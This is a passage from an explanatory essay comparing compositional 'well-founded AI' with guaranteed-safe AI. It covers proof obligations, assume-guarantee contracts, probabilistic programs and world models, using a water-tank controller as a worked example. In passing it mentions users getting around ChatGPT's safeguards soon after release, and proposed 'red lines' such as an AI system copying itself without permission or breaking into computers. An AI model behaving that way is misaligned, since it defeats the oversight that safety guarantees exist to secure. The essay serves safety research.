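# What must be proved to call an AI system safe: understood components compared with world models and verifiers

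## The two approaches and what a proof obligation is

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will not do certain things, or will do them only with a small probability. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They run a model on many inputs, ask people to attack it, and repair what goes wrong. Two research proposals would make proof the main reason to trust a system. Compositional semantic AI builds a system from components with mathematically defined behaviour and derives the behaviour of the whole from them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his version well-founded AI. Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) requires a proof that a system's actions stay acceptable inside a mathematical model of the world, or a bound on the probability that they do, regardless of how the system was made. *Towards Guaranteed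 Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined this second family of approaches.

Testing can find a failure but cannot show that none is left. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can also give an estimate of how often a system fails, but only while conditions stay the same. A car that drives a million miles without a human taking over probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate no longer applies if other drivers learn to bully self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That theory was some way short of a formal proof, so the comparison supports understanding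 what one builds more than it supports proof.

### The basic terms

Take a controller that fills a tank with water through a valve. The rim of the tank is at 200 centimetres.

A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable. For the tank, it is that the water never rises above 200 centimetres. *Semantics* is a mathematical definition of what a component does, independent of any test of it. The level sensor's semantics might be that it reports a number within 5 centimetres of the true level once a second. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it has observed and done so far. The controller's policy could be to send the shut command at any reading of 180 or more. *Formal verification* means proving that a design meets its specification in every case the mathematics covers. A verified controller therefore cannot overfill the tank, even on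 a sequence of readings that nobody ever tried. In *If We Succeed* (*Daedalus*, 2022), Russell describes formal verification as routine outside AI, for chip designs before production and for software and security protocols before high-stakes use.

A *proof obligation* is a statement that someone must show to be true before a safety claim follows. Showing that it is true is called *discharging* it. One obligation for the tank is that the valve closes fully within 3 seconds of receiving the command and stays closed. Suppose also that the inflow raises the water by at most 2 centimetres per second and that filling starts from empty. At the last reading below 180 centimetres, the true level is below 185. The water rises by at most 2 centimetres before the next reading, a second later, and by at most 6 more while the valve closes, so it stops below 193. Discharging the obligations about the sensor,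 the inflow and the valve is harder than this arithmetic.

A *probabilistic program* defines a probability distribution and is used to state a model and reason from evidence. Russell's 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, give an example a few lines long for detecting a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many logins and has them vouch for each other. The program draws the number of people from a distribution centred on about a thousand, makes roughly 95% of them honest, and gives each honest person one login and each dishonest person typically about a hundred. Two logins with the same owner that have done business together recommend each other with probability 0.99. Given a real record of transactions and recommendations, an inference algorithm can compute the probability that two logins share an owner. Larger models start as short programs too. Russell writes that the monitoring system for the Comprehensive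 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began as one that took only a few minutes to write.

A probabilistic program has semantics in the full sense because its text defines a probability distribution, and one can prove things about that distribution without running the program. This makes such programs useful to both proposals. Russell wants to build the AI system itself out of them, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend them for describing the world around the system.

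### Two safety claims

The compositional claim is that if every part meets its definition and the parts are joined in a specified way, the whole has a specified property. The sum for the tank was a claim of this kind. Anyone who makes such a claim must provide a definition of each part, evidence that each real part meets its definition, and a derivation of the whole's property from those definitions and the way the parts are joined.

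The world-model approach instead claims that, in a given model of the world, a given policy breaks a given rule with at most a given probability. Suppose the model of the tank adds that the valve sticks open in at most 1 fill out of 10,000, and is otherwise unchanged. Then the probability of an overflow is at most 1 in 10,000 per fill. Nobody has to know how the controller works inside. It could be a neural network that sees only the latest reading, in whole centimetres from 0 to 200. A *verifier*, the procedure that proves or bounds how far a system satisfies its specification, can run the network on all 201 readings and confirm that it sends the shut command for every reading of 180 or above. Anyone who makes this claim must show that the model is adequate, that the specification captures what people care about, and that the verifier is correct.

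Real systems have far too many inputs to check this way, and most of the difficulty comes from the gap between 201 readings and everything a robot's camera might see. But in the tank example, both claims rely on the valve's closing time, which is a component's guarantee in the compositional claim and part of the world model in the other. If the real valve takes 10 seconds, both proofs remain mathematically valid, but neither ensures that the floor is protected.

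### Russell's statements on well-founded AI

In the 2022 essay, Russell presented the compositional idea as part of a forecast. He expected the field to return to systems composed from "modular, semantically well-defined representations" that rest on logic and probability theory, with deep learning connecting them to raw perception. He added that nobody has to write such representations by hand, because a system can learn them from data, as scientists learned theirs.

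By then Russell had a matching project, funded by a 2022 fellowship from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences for work with two Berkeley colleagues, Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung. In a 2023 interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he explained "well-founded" as a rigorous understanding of how the system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. According to the project page, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, the project combines probabilistic programming languages with a theory of component-based agent design and with formal verification. The page lists five papers on parts of the problem, such as inference for probabilistic programs, program synthesis and look-ahead in a chess network. Judging by their titles, none of them derives a safety property for a whole agent.

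The fullest definition is in the 2023 slides, where Russell lists four features. Well-founded AI

- builds on a rigorous semantic substrate that people can take apart, such as a probabilistic programming language;
- derives the properties of the whole agent from precisely defined parts and the rules for joining them;
- runs on software that engineers have formally verified;
- belongs to a secure ecosystem, in which software carries proofs of safety and hardware refuses to run software without them.

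Only the semantic substrate and the derivation are part of the compositional claim itself. Verified software and the secure ecosystem strengthen what engineers call the *trusted base*, which is everything the proof depends on but does not check. A theorem about a program is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the program or an intruder replaces it.

That July, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that AI had for most of its history worked by "deliberate, component-based, mathematically rigorous design". Until deep learning, researchers broke intelligence into parts, understood each part mathematically and combined them, and they could mostly predict what the result would do. This history gives the proposal less support than it needs, because being able to mostly predict a system's behaviour is much weaker than having a theorem about it. Russell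 acknowledged the gap, saying that the field did not understand enough to write a regulation requiring a standard design with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, as exists for nuclear plants.

The testimony closes with four lines of work on systems that are safe by design: well-founded AI, methods that learn human preferences, formal oracles (AI systems confined to provably sound reasoning steps), and formal methods in computer science generally. Russell added that any formal guarantee of safety would require the small overlap between formal methods and AI research to grow considerably. On this view, defining a system's components well does not provide the tools for proving things about them.

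In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a later talk at a meeting of the research organisation FAR.AI, Russell put the definition more informally. He said developers should build AI out of elements they understand, "composed in ways we understand", so that they can analyse the whole structure as engineers analyse a power plant or an aeroplane. He objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it treats the system as something that has landed from outer space and that safety researchers have to tame. He argued that it is better to make safe AI in the first place, and that if the builders do the job right, "we don't have to do any testing". That last claim goes too far. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying memory chips. The proofs did not cover those chips, so somebody still has to test whether the parts match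 their definitions.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and who wrote it

The GS AI paper appeared in May 2024 with seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford, led the drafting. The approach requires three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how actions change the world and how uncertain those changes are; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The formal definition allows guarantees of several strengths, from outright proof to an estimate that improves with more computation.

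The two approaches share authors, so they are not the work of rival schools. Russell is the paper's fourth author, and the acknowledgements list both him and Seshia, his partner on the well-founded AI project, among its six core authors. The paper traces its origin to the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where Russell, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark discovered how similar their agendas were.

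Dalrymple and colleagues count "Russell (2022)" among their central examples of GS AI, but this is weaker evidence of the overlap than it looks. The citation is to a conference paper called "Provably beneficial artificial intelligence", which, judging by its title, belongs to Russell's research on machines that are uncertain about human preferences, a separate line from well-founded AI. The technical sections contain better evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting the top-level proof obligation into smaller obligations on individual components, which is a form of compositional reasoning. They also endorse a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for hardware and software modules, each with its own proof of compliance, that engineers would assemble into larger modules and then verify those too. Finally, they cite a paper from Russell's fellowship, on inference for probabilistic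 programs, as a possible aid to building world models.

The two proposals are compatible, though they seem to disagree about black-box AI. According to the 2023 slides, black-box AI is unlikely to support the assurance people require. The GS AI paper, which Russell co-wrote a year later, is agnostic about how the core AI was produced and allows a guarantee even for a system nobody can interpret. Its safety argument doesn't rely on the black box, because a verifier has to approve the system's output before that output reaches the world. GS AI still calls for parts with a clear meaning, but in the world model, which people should be able to read and audit, rather than in the agent.

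Whether it is easier to model the world or to interpret the policy depends on which of the two is simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much less complex than a policy that plays chess well, which favours modelling the world and leaving the policy opaque. They also grant that the world may sometimes be too hard to model adequately, in which case it may be easier to use an interpretable policy and prove guarantees about it directly. They call the choice an empirical question for each domain. A driving system's surroundings include people, and nobody has a set of rules that describes how people behave. For a small controller inside a well-understood machine, either approach might work.

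A developer can also have to meet both sets of obligations. The research agenda of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants safety properties specified before deployment, includes precise safety objectives, explicit assumptions, and the question of whether guarantees still hold when engineers combine systems with tools, people and institutions. RESI describes this as work still to be done, and the agenda is not evidence that the parts will fit together.

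### Russell's position in 2026

Russell has not changed his view of how to build AI. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports that, before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he described the field as "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits when it should develop more expressive approaches based on programs. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that, at the summit, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and dismissed attempts to add safety afterwards. A headline in The Information that autumn, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, attributes a bleaker view to him, but it concerns the goals of AI systems and gives no reason to think he has changed his mind about how to build them.

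Russell's demands on developers sound more and more like the world-model claim. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. His solution, which he had already proposed in the FAR.AI talk, is to demand proof about a few "red lines" that people can define reasonably clearly, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. In a January 2026 webinar he attached rates to them. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he thought society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. Knowing what each component does is not enough to calculate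 such a rate, because somebody also has to model how often the world puts the system in a position to do harm.

The compositional approach has a more basic problem, which is that programs are hard to train. Russell told Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, in *TI pioneer* that researchers train circuits instead because a small change to a program usually breaks it, so there is no smooth path from a poor program to a good one. He wondered whether somebody could design a sturdier programming language, in which code would improve gradually under small changes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, at least for world models, having language models write the programs and human experts audit them.

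## Proving a system safe from the semantics of its components

The compositional claim breaks down into five proof obligations. Anyone who makes it has to

1. give each component a semantics;
2. prove that the component's code implements that semantics;
3. prove the component's *contract*, which pairs an assumption about what the component receives with a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does;
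4. prove that each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and from what the whole system may assume about its surroundings;
5. prove that the guarantees together imply the property wanted of the system.

Separate teams can do most of the work on semantics, code and contracts, one component each. Matching assumptions to guarantees requires considering the components together, because two correct components can still form a faulty system.

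### One component at a time

A common way to give a component a semantics is to describe it as a *Moore machine*, which has a set of internal states, a rule that computes its output from the current state, and a rule that computes the next state from the current state and the latest input. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) generalises this format to systems whose next state is random and to systems that follow differential equations. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's affiliation on the GS AI paper, funded this work, so the world-model camp also funds compositional theory.

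A proof that one component's code implements its semantics can depend on how other components behave. Code usually takes several small steps where the semantics takes one, and the proof has to show that the small steps never add up to something the semantics forbids. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Each subtraction is a single step in the semantics, but in the code the first process copies b, compares a with the copy, and then subtracts the copy. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an outdated value. The code therefore implements its semantics only if b stays fixed while a is larger, which the other process ensures.

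To prove a contract, one normally looks for an *invariant*, a statement about the component's internal state that stays true at every step. Write φ for the invariant, α for the assumption about inputs and γ for the guarantee about outputs. For a Moore machine, Capucci and Myers reduce the contract to two implications:

- φ(state) and α(input) ⇒ φ(next state)
- φ(state) ⇒ γ(output)

If φ also holds in the starting state, it holds for as long as the inputs satisfy α, and the outputs satisfy γ throughout.

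Finding the invariant φ is often the hard part. *Composition* (Lamport, 1998) shows how easily a proof goes wrong without it. Under a clock's semantics, 12 is followed by 1 and any other hour goes up by one. A more detailed design computes the next hour as (hour mod 12) + 1. The two rules agree for hours 1 to 12, but from hour 25 the first gives 26 and the second gives 2. The proof therefore needs the invariant that the hour always lies between 1 and 12.

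### Joining two components

M₁ and M₂ are the semantics of two components, A₁ and A₂ are their assumptions, and G₁ and G₂ are their guarantees. A is what we may assume about the whole system's environment, and G is the property we want the system to have. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Obligation | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Each component meets its contract (3) | M₁ ∧ A₁ ⇒ G₁ and M₂ ∧ A₂ ⇒ G₂ |
| The assumptions hold (4) | A ∧ G₂ ⇒ A₁ and A ∧ G₁ ⇒ A₂ |
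| The system property follows (5) | A ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ⇒ G |

The goal is to prove M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ A ⇒ G. No formula in the table contains both M₁ and M₂, so nobody has to reason about the inner workings of both components at once. If each component has a million states, the pair can have a trillion, but with the contracts, the prover doesn't have to explore them all.

If the first component feeds the second and receives nothing back, A₁ has to follow from A alone. The proof derives A₁ from A, then G₁ from the first contract, then A₂ from A and G₁, and finally G₂ from the second contract.

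In the tank example, treat the sensor and controller as one component and the valve as the other. The assumption A is that filling starts from empty and that the inflow raises the water by at most 2 centimetres per second. The controller's guarantee is that it sends the shut command before the water reaches 187 centimetres. Suppose that, according to its data sheet, the valve closes fully within 3 seconds if the command stays on throughout. The two guarantees imply that the water stops below 193 centimetres, but the valve's assumption must also be proved, and it is false. The controller sends the command at any reading of 180 or more, and the sensor can be off by 5 centimetres. A reading of 181 can be followed a second later by one of 178, at which the controller drops the command and the valve opens again. The tank may therefore overflow even though both components meet their contracts.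 The fix is to make the controller keep sending the command once it has started, and to include this in its guarantee.

Software can check many such joints. *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) covers contracts made of linear inequalities, such as a limit on how far a signal strays from its target. To test whether A and G₁ imply A₂, the method computes the worst violation of A₂ that A and G₁ allow. The implication holds if even the worst case does not violate A₂. Each computation is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and a system of n components needs n + 1 of them.

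Sometimes designers have contracts for the parts and want to know what contract the whole satisfies. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compute it for contracts about behaviour over time, including requirements that something happen again and again. The hard part is eliminating every signal that runs between components, because the result should mention only the system's outer inputs and outputs. In one family of tests with true-or-false signals, this took 0.06 seconds for two internal signals, 27 seconds for six, and more than ten minutes for eight. In tests with numerical signals and linear constraints, it took less than a second for up to eight. The method also loses some precision, so it may demand more of the environment than the components need, which is inconvenient but safe.

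### Circular assumptions and induction over time

Agents act in loops, in which a controller's output changes what its sensor reads next. Each component's guarantee can therefore depend on the other's, and when it does, we can prove something false with the formulas in the table.

Suppose two parts copy each other without delay, so that the first always sets x equal to y and the second always sets y equal to x. Each part satisfies the contract "if the input is always 1, the output is always 1", and each part's guarantee is exactly the other's assumption. Together, the contracts still don't prove that x and y are always 1, because both could be 0 forever. The contracts support only each other, and nothing outside them establishes that either input is 1.

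Maier gives an even simpler counterexample in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*. Both components allow any behaviour, and both contracts assume and guarantee the same property. Each component meets its contract because the guarantee follows from the assumption, but neither component makes the property true.

A loop without delay can also have no solution. In an example from *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems*, one component guarantees y = d + u + 1 and the other guarantees u = y + 1, where d is an outside disturbance between −1 and 1. Together the equations require d = −2, which is outside that range, so no behaviour satisfies both guarantees. Any safety property can be proved from such a contradiction. A prover who doesn't check that the combined guarantees allow at least one behaviour may therefore produce a valid proof about a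 system that cannot exist.

To repair the copying pair, give the first part a delay of one time step and an initial value of 1. Now x starts at 1, and at each later time x equals the value y had one step before, while y still copies x at once. The contracts change too:

- First part: x is 1 at time 0, and if y is 1 up to time t, then x is 1 up to time t + 1.
- Second part: if x is 1 up to time t, then y is 1 up to time t.

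At time 0, x is 1, and y is also 1 because it copies x. Suppose both have been 1 up to time t. Then x is 1 at time t + 1 because y was 1 at time t, and y is 1 at time t + 1 because it copies x. By induction, both are 1 forever. The proof depends on the initial value as well as the delay. If x started at 0, the first part would break its contract at time 0, and checking that part alone would reveal this.

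Abadi and Lamport turned this repair into a general rule. Under their rule, a contract means that if the assumption holds up to time n, the guarantee holds up to time n + 1. A component can therefore break its guarantee only after its environment has broken the assumption. In a closed loop, where the components form each other's environment, no component can be the first to break its guarantee, so every guarantee holds.

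The argument works for *safety properties*, which a system can violate only at some definite moment, but not for *liveness properties*, which say that something eventually happens. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes that start at 0 and copy each other's values. The contracts "always 0 if the other is always 0" correctly imply that both values stay at 0. The contracts "eventually 1 if the other is eventually 1" are also true of these processes, but neither value ever becomes 1. Neither process is ever the first to violate "eventually 1", because at any moment a later 1 would still satisfy it. For an AI system, "never exceeds the dose" is a safety property in this sense, and "eventually hands control back" is a liveness property.

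Circular reasoning can still be valid in a liveness proof if the prover makes the passage of time explicit. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) does this for a processor design that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only if its operands arrive, which happens only if earlier instructions finish. McMillan drew a graph of which claims rely on which, and required every cycle to contain at least one step where the proof assumes a claim only up to the previous moment. This works here because the instruction that produces a value always enters the machine before the one that consumes it. The proof reduced to five small checks, which took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor and covered any number of registers and execution units.

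Tools often require every loop to contain a delay. *Circular assignments* (2002), a page from the manual of the model checker SMV, treats any cycle of zero-delay assignments as an error, even in programs equivalent to harmless ones. A Moore machine has the delay built in, since its output depends on its state and a new input can affect only the next state. Requiring a delay rules out some sound designs. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) notes that loops without a delay can be useful to engineers, and that some of these circuits still produce definite outputs.

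Maier proved that, within a broad class of circular rules, any rule that never proves anything false and can be applied by looking at one component at a time will fail to prove some true conclusions. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) had found the same incompleteness in several existing circular rules. A failed compositional proof is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The system may be safe, and proving it may require a different division into parts or a direct argument about the whole.

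### Whether composition makes proofs easier

Lamport came to doubt that these rules were worth the trouble. In his view, ordinary mathematics already breaks any proof into small steps, and dividing it by component is only one way to do so, seldom the best. An engineer splits her calculations about a bridge into steps without designing the bridge as a set of smaller bridges. The objection bears on Russell's proposal, which relies on comparisons with engineering. Knowing what every part means makes a proof about the whole possible, but the natural steps of that proof may be cases such as "the sensor works" and "the sensor has failed", which don't match the division into parts.

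The evidence on the other side comes mostly from automated proof. Lamport himself reported, in a paper with Abadi, that decomposition let automatic procedures handle verifications that had previously needed human guidance. More recently, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) studied protocols that keep several computers in agreement. An invariant for a whole protocol must stay true after every step that any machine can take, so it tends to be long and hard to find. Dardik and Kang gave each component a contract, searched for a local invariant that proves it, and showed that the local invariants together form an invariant of the whole system.

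The harder of Dardik and Kang's two case studies was a protocol used by the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for it. Their method found one with some human help. Two case studies are a small sample, but the result suggests that composition helps most when a machine has to search for the proof, whereas Lamport's complaint was mainly about how people should write one.

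### Programs that define probabilities

The contracts so far specify what must always happen. Contracts that tolerate a small probability of failure need extra rules, but first they need components whose semantics includes probability. Russell proposes probabilistic programs for this purpose.

Each run of Russell's Sybil-attack program produces one possible world of people, logins, transactions and recommendations. The program denotes a distribution because it gives every such world a probability, which one finds by multiplying:

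P(world) = P(number of people) × P(share who are honest) × P(who is honest, given the share) × P(logins, given who is honest) × P(transactions, given owners and honesty) × P(recommendations, given transactions, owners and honesty)

(The share of honest people is a continuous quantity, so its factor is strictly a probability density.)

Each factor comes from one line of the program. A line denotes a function that takes the values chosen so far and returns a distribution over the next value. To get the meaning of two lines in sequence, one adds up over every value b that the first line might produce:

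P(c given a) = Σ P₁(b given a) × P₂(c given b)

For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum. This is how the meaning of a program composes, and the formula doesn't depend on how either line works inside. Someone who finds a better model of how people recommend each other can replace that line without changing the other factors.

In the program, each honest person has only one login, so in every world the program can produce, two different logins with the same owner belong to a dishonest person. This is a theorem about the program, but it is false in a world where honest people have separate logins for work and home.

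Evidence changes the distribution. Suppose two logins have traded with each other, and the odds that they share an owner are 1 to 9. After a trade, logins with the same owner recommend each other with probability 0.99. Suppose logins with different owners do so with probability 0.11, a number that Russell's slides don't specify. If one of the logins then recommends the other, the odds become 9 to 9, because a recommendation is nine times as likely when the owner is shared. The probability of a shared owner therefore rises from 10% to 50%. The updated distribution is called the *posterior*.

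Programs that draw random functions, such as an unknown curve through a set of measurements, need more elaborate mathematics because the usual theory of probability has no satisfactory way to put distributions on all functions. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton presents a replacement called quasi-Borel spaces, in which functions are values like any other, so a language with random functions can still have a full semantics.

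### The exact posterior and the inference that runs

The semantics defines the posterior, but a computer still has to calculate it. In the Sybil program, a thousand people can be honest or dishonest in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, even without counting the ways logins could be assigned to them. Russell says in his 2022 essay that probabilistic languages come with general-purpose inference algorithms, so a new problem requires no new derivations, "in principle, at least". In practice, those algorithms nearly always approximate the posterior.

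A small example from Staton shows how wide the gap can be. A program draws a candidate's share of the vote uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulates a poll of 100 voters. The real poll comes out 51 to 49 in the candidate's favor. Under the program's semantics, the probability that the candidate is really ahead is about 0.579. Staton approximates this probability as 0.58 by *rejection sampling*. This method runs the program millions of times, discards every run whose simulated poll differs from the real one, and calculates the fraction of the remaining runs in which the candidate is ahead.

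If the algorithm compares only the totals, it keeps about one run in 101, and a million runs give the answer to within roughly 0.01. If it instead compares the polls voter by voter, the posterior is exactly the same, because the order of the votes carries no information about who is ahead. But it then keeps only about one run in 10³¹, so the computation will never finish in practice. We therefore can't tell from the semantics whether a feasible computation will get near the right answer.

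Faster methods can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Staton's slides include an example by Lew and colleagues in which a language model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A common shortcut blocks only the fragments that would immediately break the rule. It allows "mortg", which has five letters but can't be completed within the limit, so the model gets stuck. The shortcut enforces the rule at every step but still samples from the wrong distribution, because the correct posterior would have made such a beginning unlikely from the start.

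The size of the error is critical for safety. If an agent may act only when the probability of a collision is below one in a million, an inference algorithm accurate to within 0.01 gives no basis for the decision, even if the program is a perfect model.

Ścibior and colleagues, in *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* (2018), used quasi-Borel spaces to prove the correctness of two standard families of inference algorithms, sequential Monte Carlo and Metropolis–Hastings. For Metropolis–Hastings, which moves randomly from one possible world to another, correctness means that a step leaves the posterior unchanged once the algorithm has reached it. This doesn't establish how many steps the algorithm needs to reach the posterior. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (2023), verified executable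 code. They built a compiler for programs with discrete choices and proved, in the proof assistant Coq, that the frequencies of the samples converge to the probabilities the program defines, provided that the source of random bits is fair.

Convergence guarantees hold only in the limit, but a deployed system stops after a finite time. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents a method that computes lower and upper bounds on the exact posterior, so it can reveal when a sampler has settled on a wrong answer. A safety proof can use such bounds directly, but as programs grow, the bounds need a lot of computation or become too wide to be useful. The languages are also developing faster than the inference algorithms. Staton lists as a current challenge how to define Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard inference method,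 over the infinite-dimensional space behind his language.

A compositional proof for an agent that reasons with probabilistic programs has to include the inference algorithm as a component with its own contract. The contract should bound the error of the answer the algorithm returns in the time available, and the proof of the agent's behaviour should hold for any error within that bound.

### Properties of a whole agent

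Russell's definition of well-founded AI requires properties of the agent, which go beyond properties of a program. He and Zilberstein derived one such property in *Optimal Composition of Real-Time Systems* (1996). The paper studies *anytime algorithms*, whose answers improve with more running time. Each algorithm has a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its answer for a given running time and input quality. Zilberstein and Russell asked what these profiles imply about a system built from several such algorithms.

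Take a robot that first interprets a camera image and then plans a route. Let q₁(t) be the quality of the interpretation after t seconds, and q₂(q, s) the quality of a plan made in s seconds from an interpretation of quality q. With T seconds in all, the best the robot can do is

Q(T) = the maximum over t of q₂(q₁(t), T − t)

This is a performance profile for the whole robot, derived from the profiles of its parts. Zilberstein and Russell proved that finding the best division of time is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also proved that, for a large class of programs, optimising each small piece separately still gives the best overall division.

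Each part can be interrupted at any time and still give an answer, but composing the parts also destroys this property, because a robot interrupted while it is interpreting the image has no plan. They showed how to restore the property by running the whole system with a time limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, and keeping the latest finished plan. If an interruption comes after 14 seconds, the runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds have finished. In general, the last finished run had more than a quarter of the time that has passed, so the robot's plan is always at least as good as one made in a quarter of the time with a known deadline.

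Russell's definition calls for this kind of derivation, but this one establishes expected quality, not safety. The proof of the composition also relies on performance profiles, which are less rigorous than a semantics. Developers usually measure a profile by running the algorithm on many examples, so the result holds for inputs that resemble those examples.

Some properties don't compose. *Noninterference*, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that secret users' actions don't affect what public users can observe. *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that two systems can each satisfy a natural version of this definition but leak information when connected.

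In his example, each of two machines handles secret messages and at some point announces publicly whether it has handled an odd or an even number of them. Alone, either machine is secure, because it also sends secret messages at random, so an observer who hears "odd" cannot tell whether a secret user contributed. The example then connects the machines so that each receives every secret message the other sends, and both stop counting at the same moment. Both count all the messages that pass between them, but the first also counts those that arrive from outside. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that a secret user has been active.

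A safety property such as "the water never passes 200 centimetres" is true or false of each single run. Joining components can only remove runs that each would have allowed alone, so it preserves such a property. Noninterference requires that for every run with secret activity there is another run, without that activity, that looks the same to the public. Joining components can remove that second run, so the combined system can violate noninterference even when each component satisfies it.

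Code that provably implements its semantics can still leak a secret, for the same reason. A semantics that allows a component to output any bit reveals nothing about a secret bit, but code that always outputs the secret bit also satisfies that semantics. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that is preserved when components are composed. A proof that an agent keeps data private has to use such a property from the start, because the usual contract rules don't provide one.

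### NET-VISA

The best-known system built in the style that Russell recommends is NET-VISA, which analyses signals from the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, as do earthquakes, which are far more common. Sensors around the world pick up these waves along with a lot of noise, and the task is to work out which events caused which signals, and where and when those events happened.

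NET-VISA's model has parts that people can read separately. One describes where and how often seismic events happen, another describes how waves travel through the Earth, and a third describes how likely each station is to detect those waves and how often it raises a false alarm. The inference algorithm searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals together. According to Russell, the system may build internal representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables while it runs.

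Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported in *NET-VISA* (2013) that their model missed about 60% fewer events than the automatic system then in use. It also found events that the human analysts who review the network's output had missed. These results show that a model with clear semantics can be more accurate than an established system on a task that matters for international security.

These results are still measurements, and the paper proves no safety theorem, such as a limit on the probability that NET-VISA misses an explosion above a certain size. The inference algorithm searches step by step for better explanations and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Even with perfect inference, such a theorem would hold only relative to the model of waves and sensors, whose numbers come from past events. A state could try to make that model wrong by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity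 to muffle it.

### The environment assumption is a world model

Abadi and Lamport observe that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. For example, a logic circuit can produce nonsense if an input line carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. They add that a specification requiring correct behaviour in every environment might be impossible to implement, because real hardware can behave unpredictably when its inputs change at the wrong moment. The final formula, M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ A ⇒ G, therefore includes A as an assumption about the environment.

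How much A has to contain depends on what G is about. Proving that the tank's controller sends the shut command at every reading of 180 or more requires no assumption about the water, because that claim concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs. The claim that the water never passes the rim concerns an effect in the world, and its proof relied on the inflow being at most 2 centimetres per second. Suppose the real inflow is 6. At the last reading below 180, the water can be almost at 185. It can then rise by 6 before the next reading and by another 18 while the valve closes, reaching nearly 209. The tank overflows even though the sensor, the controller and the valve all behave exactly as defined.

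For any claim about effects, then, A must describe how the world behaves and responds to the system's actions, so A is a world model. The tank's model is a simple one that allows every inflow from 0 to 2 centimetres per second but assigns no probabilities to them. Adding probabilities gives the kind of model usually meant in GS AI. Replacing M₁ ∧ M₂ with a single opaque policy turns the formula into the deterministic form of the world-model claim.

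So compositional semantic AI still requires a model of the world, but that model can be smaller, because A needs to contain only the facts that the proofs use. The tank's proof, for example, needs the inflow but not the temperature. This saving shrinks as the property becomes more ambitious. A claim about harm to people depends on assumptions about what people do with the system's output, and defining the components more precisely doesn't provide those assumptions. Staton, who thinks probabilistic programs are a good candidate for writing world models, says that such a model should include physics and psychology, and asks who will write it.

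## Proving actions safe against a world model and a specification

A compositional proof treats the world as one assumption among many and deals mostly with the system's components. Guaranteed-safe AI shifts the work to describing how the AI system's actions change its surroundings and which changes are acceptable, while the system itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues define the approach in both prose and symbols.

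The prose definition sets a requirement for each of the three components. The specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof, a bound on a probability, an *asymptotic* guarantee (that an estimate approaches the right answer as computation grows without limit) or something comparable. The world model must include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

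### The formal definition

The formal version starts with a set A of actions, a set S of states of the world and a set O of observations. (A no longer stands for an assumption.) For the tank, the actions are "fill" and "shut". A state consists of the water level and the valve's position, and an observation is a sensor reading.

The policy is a function

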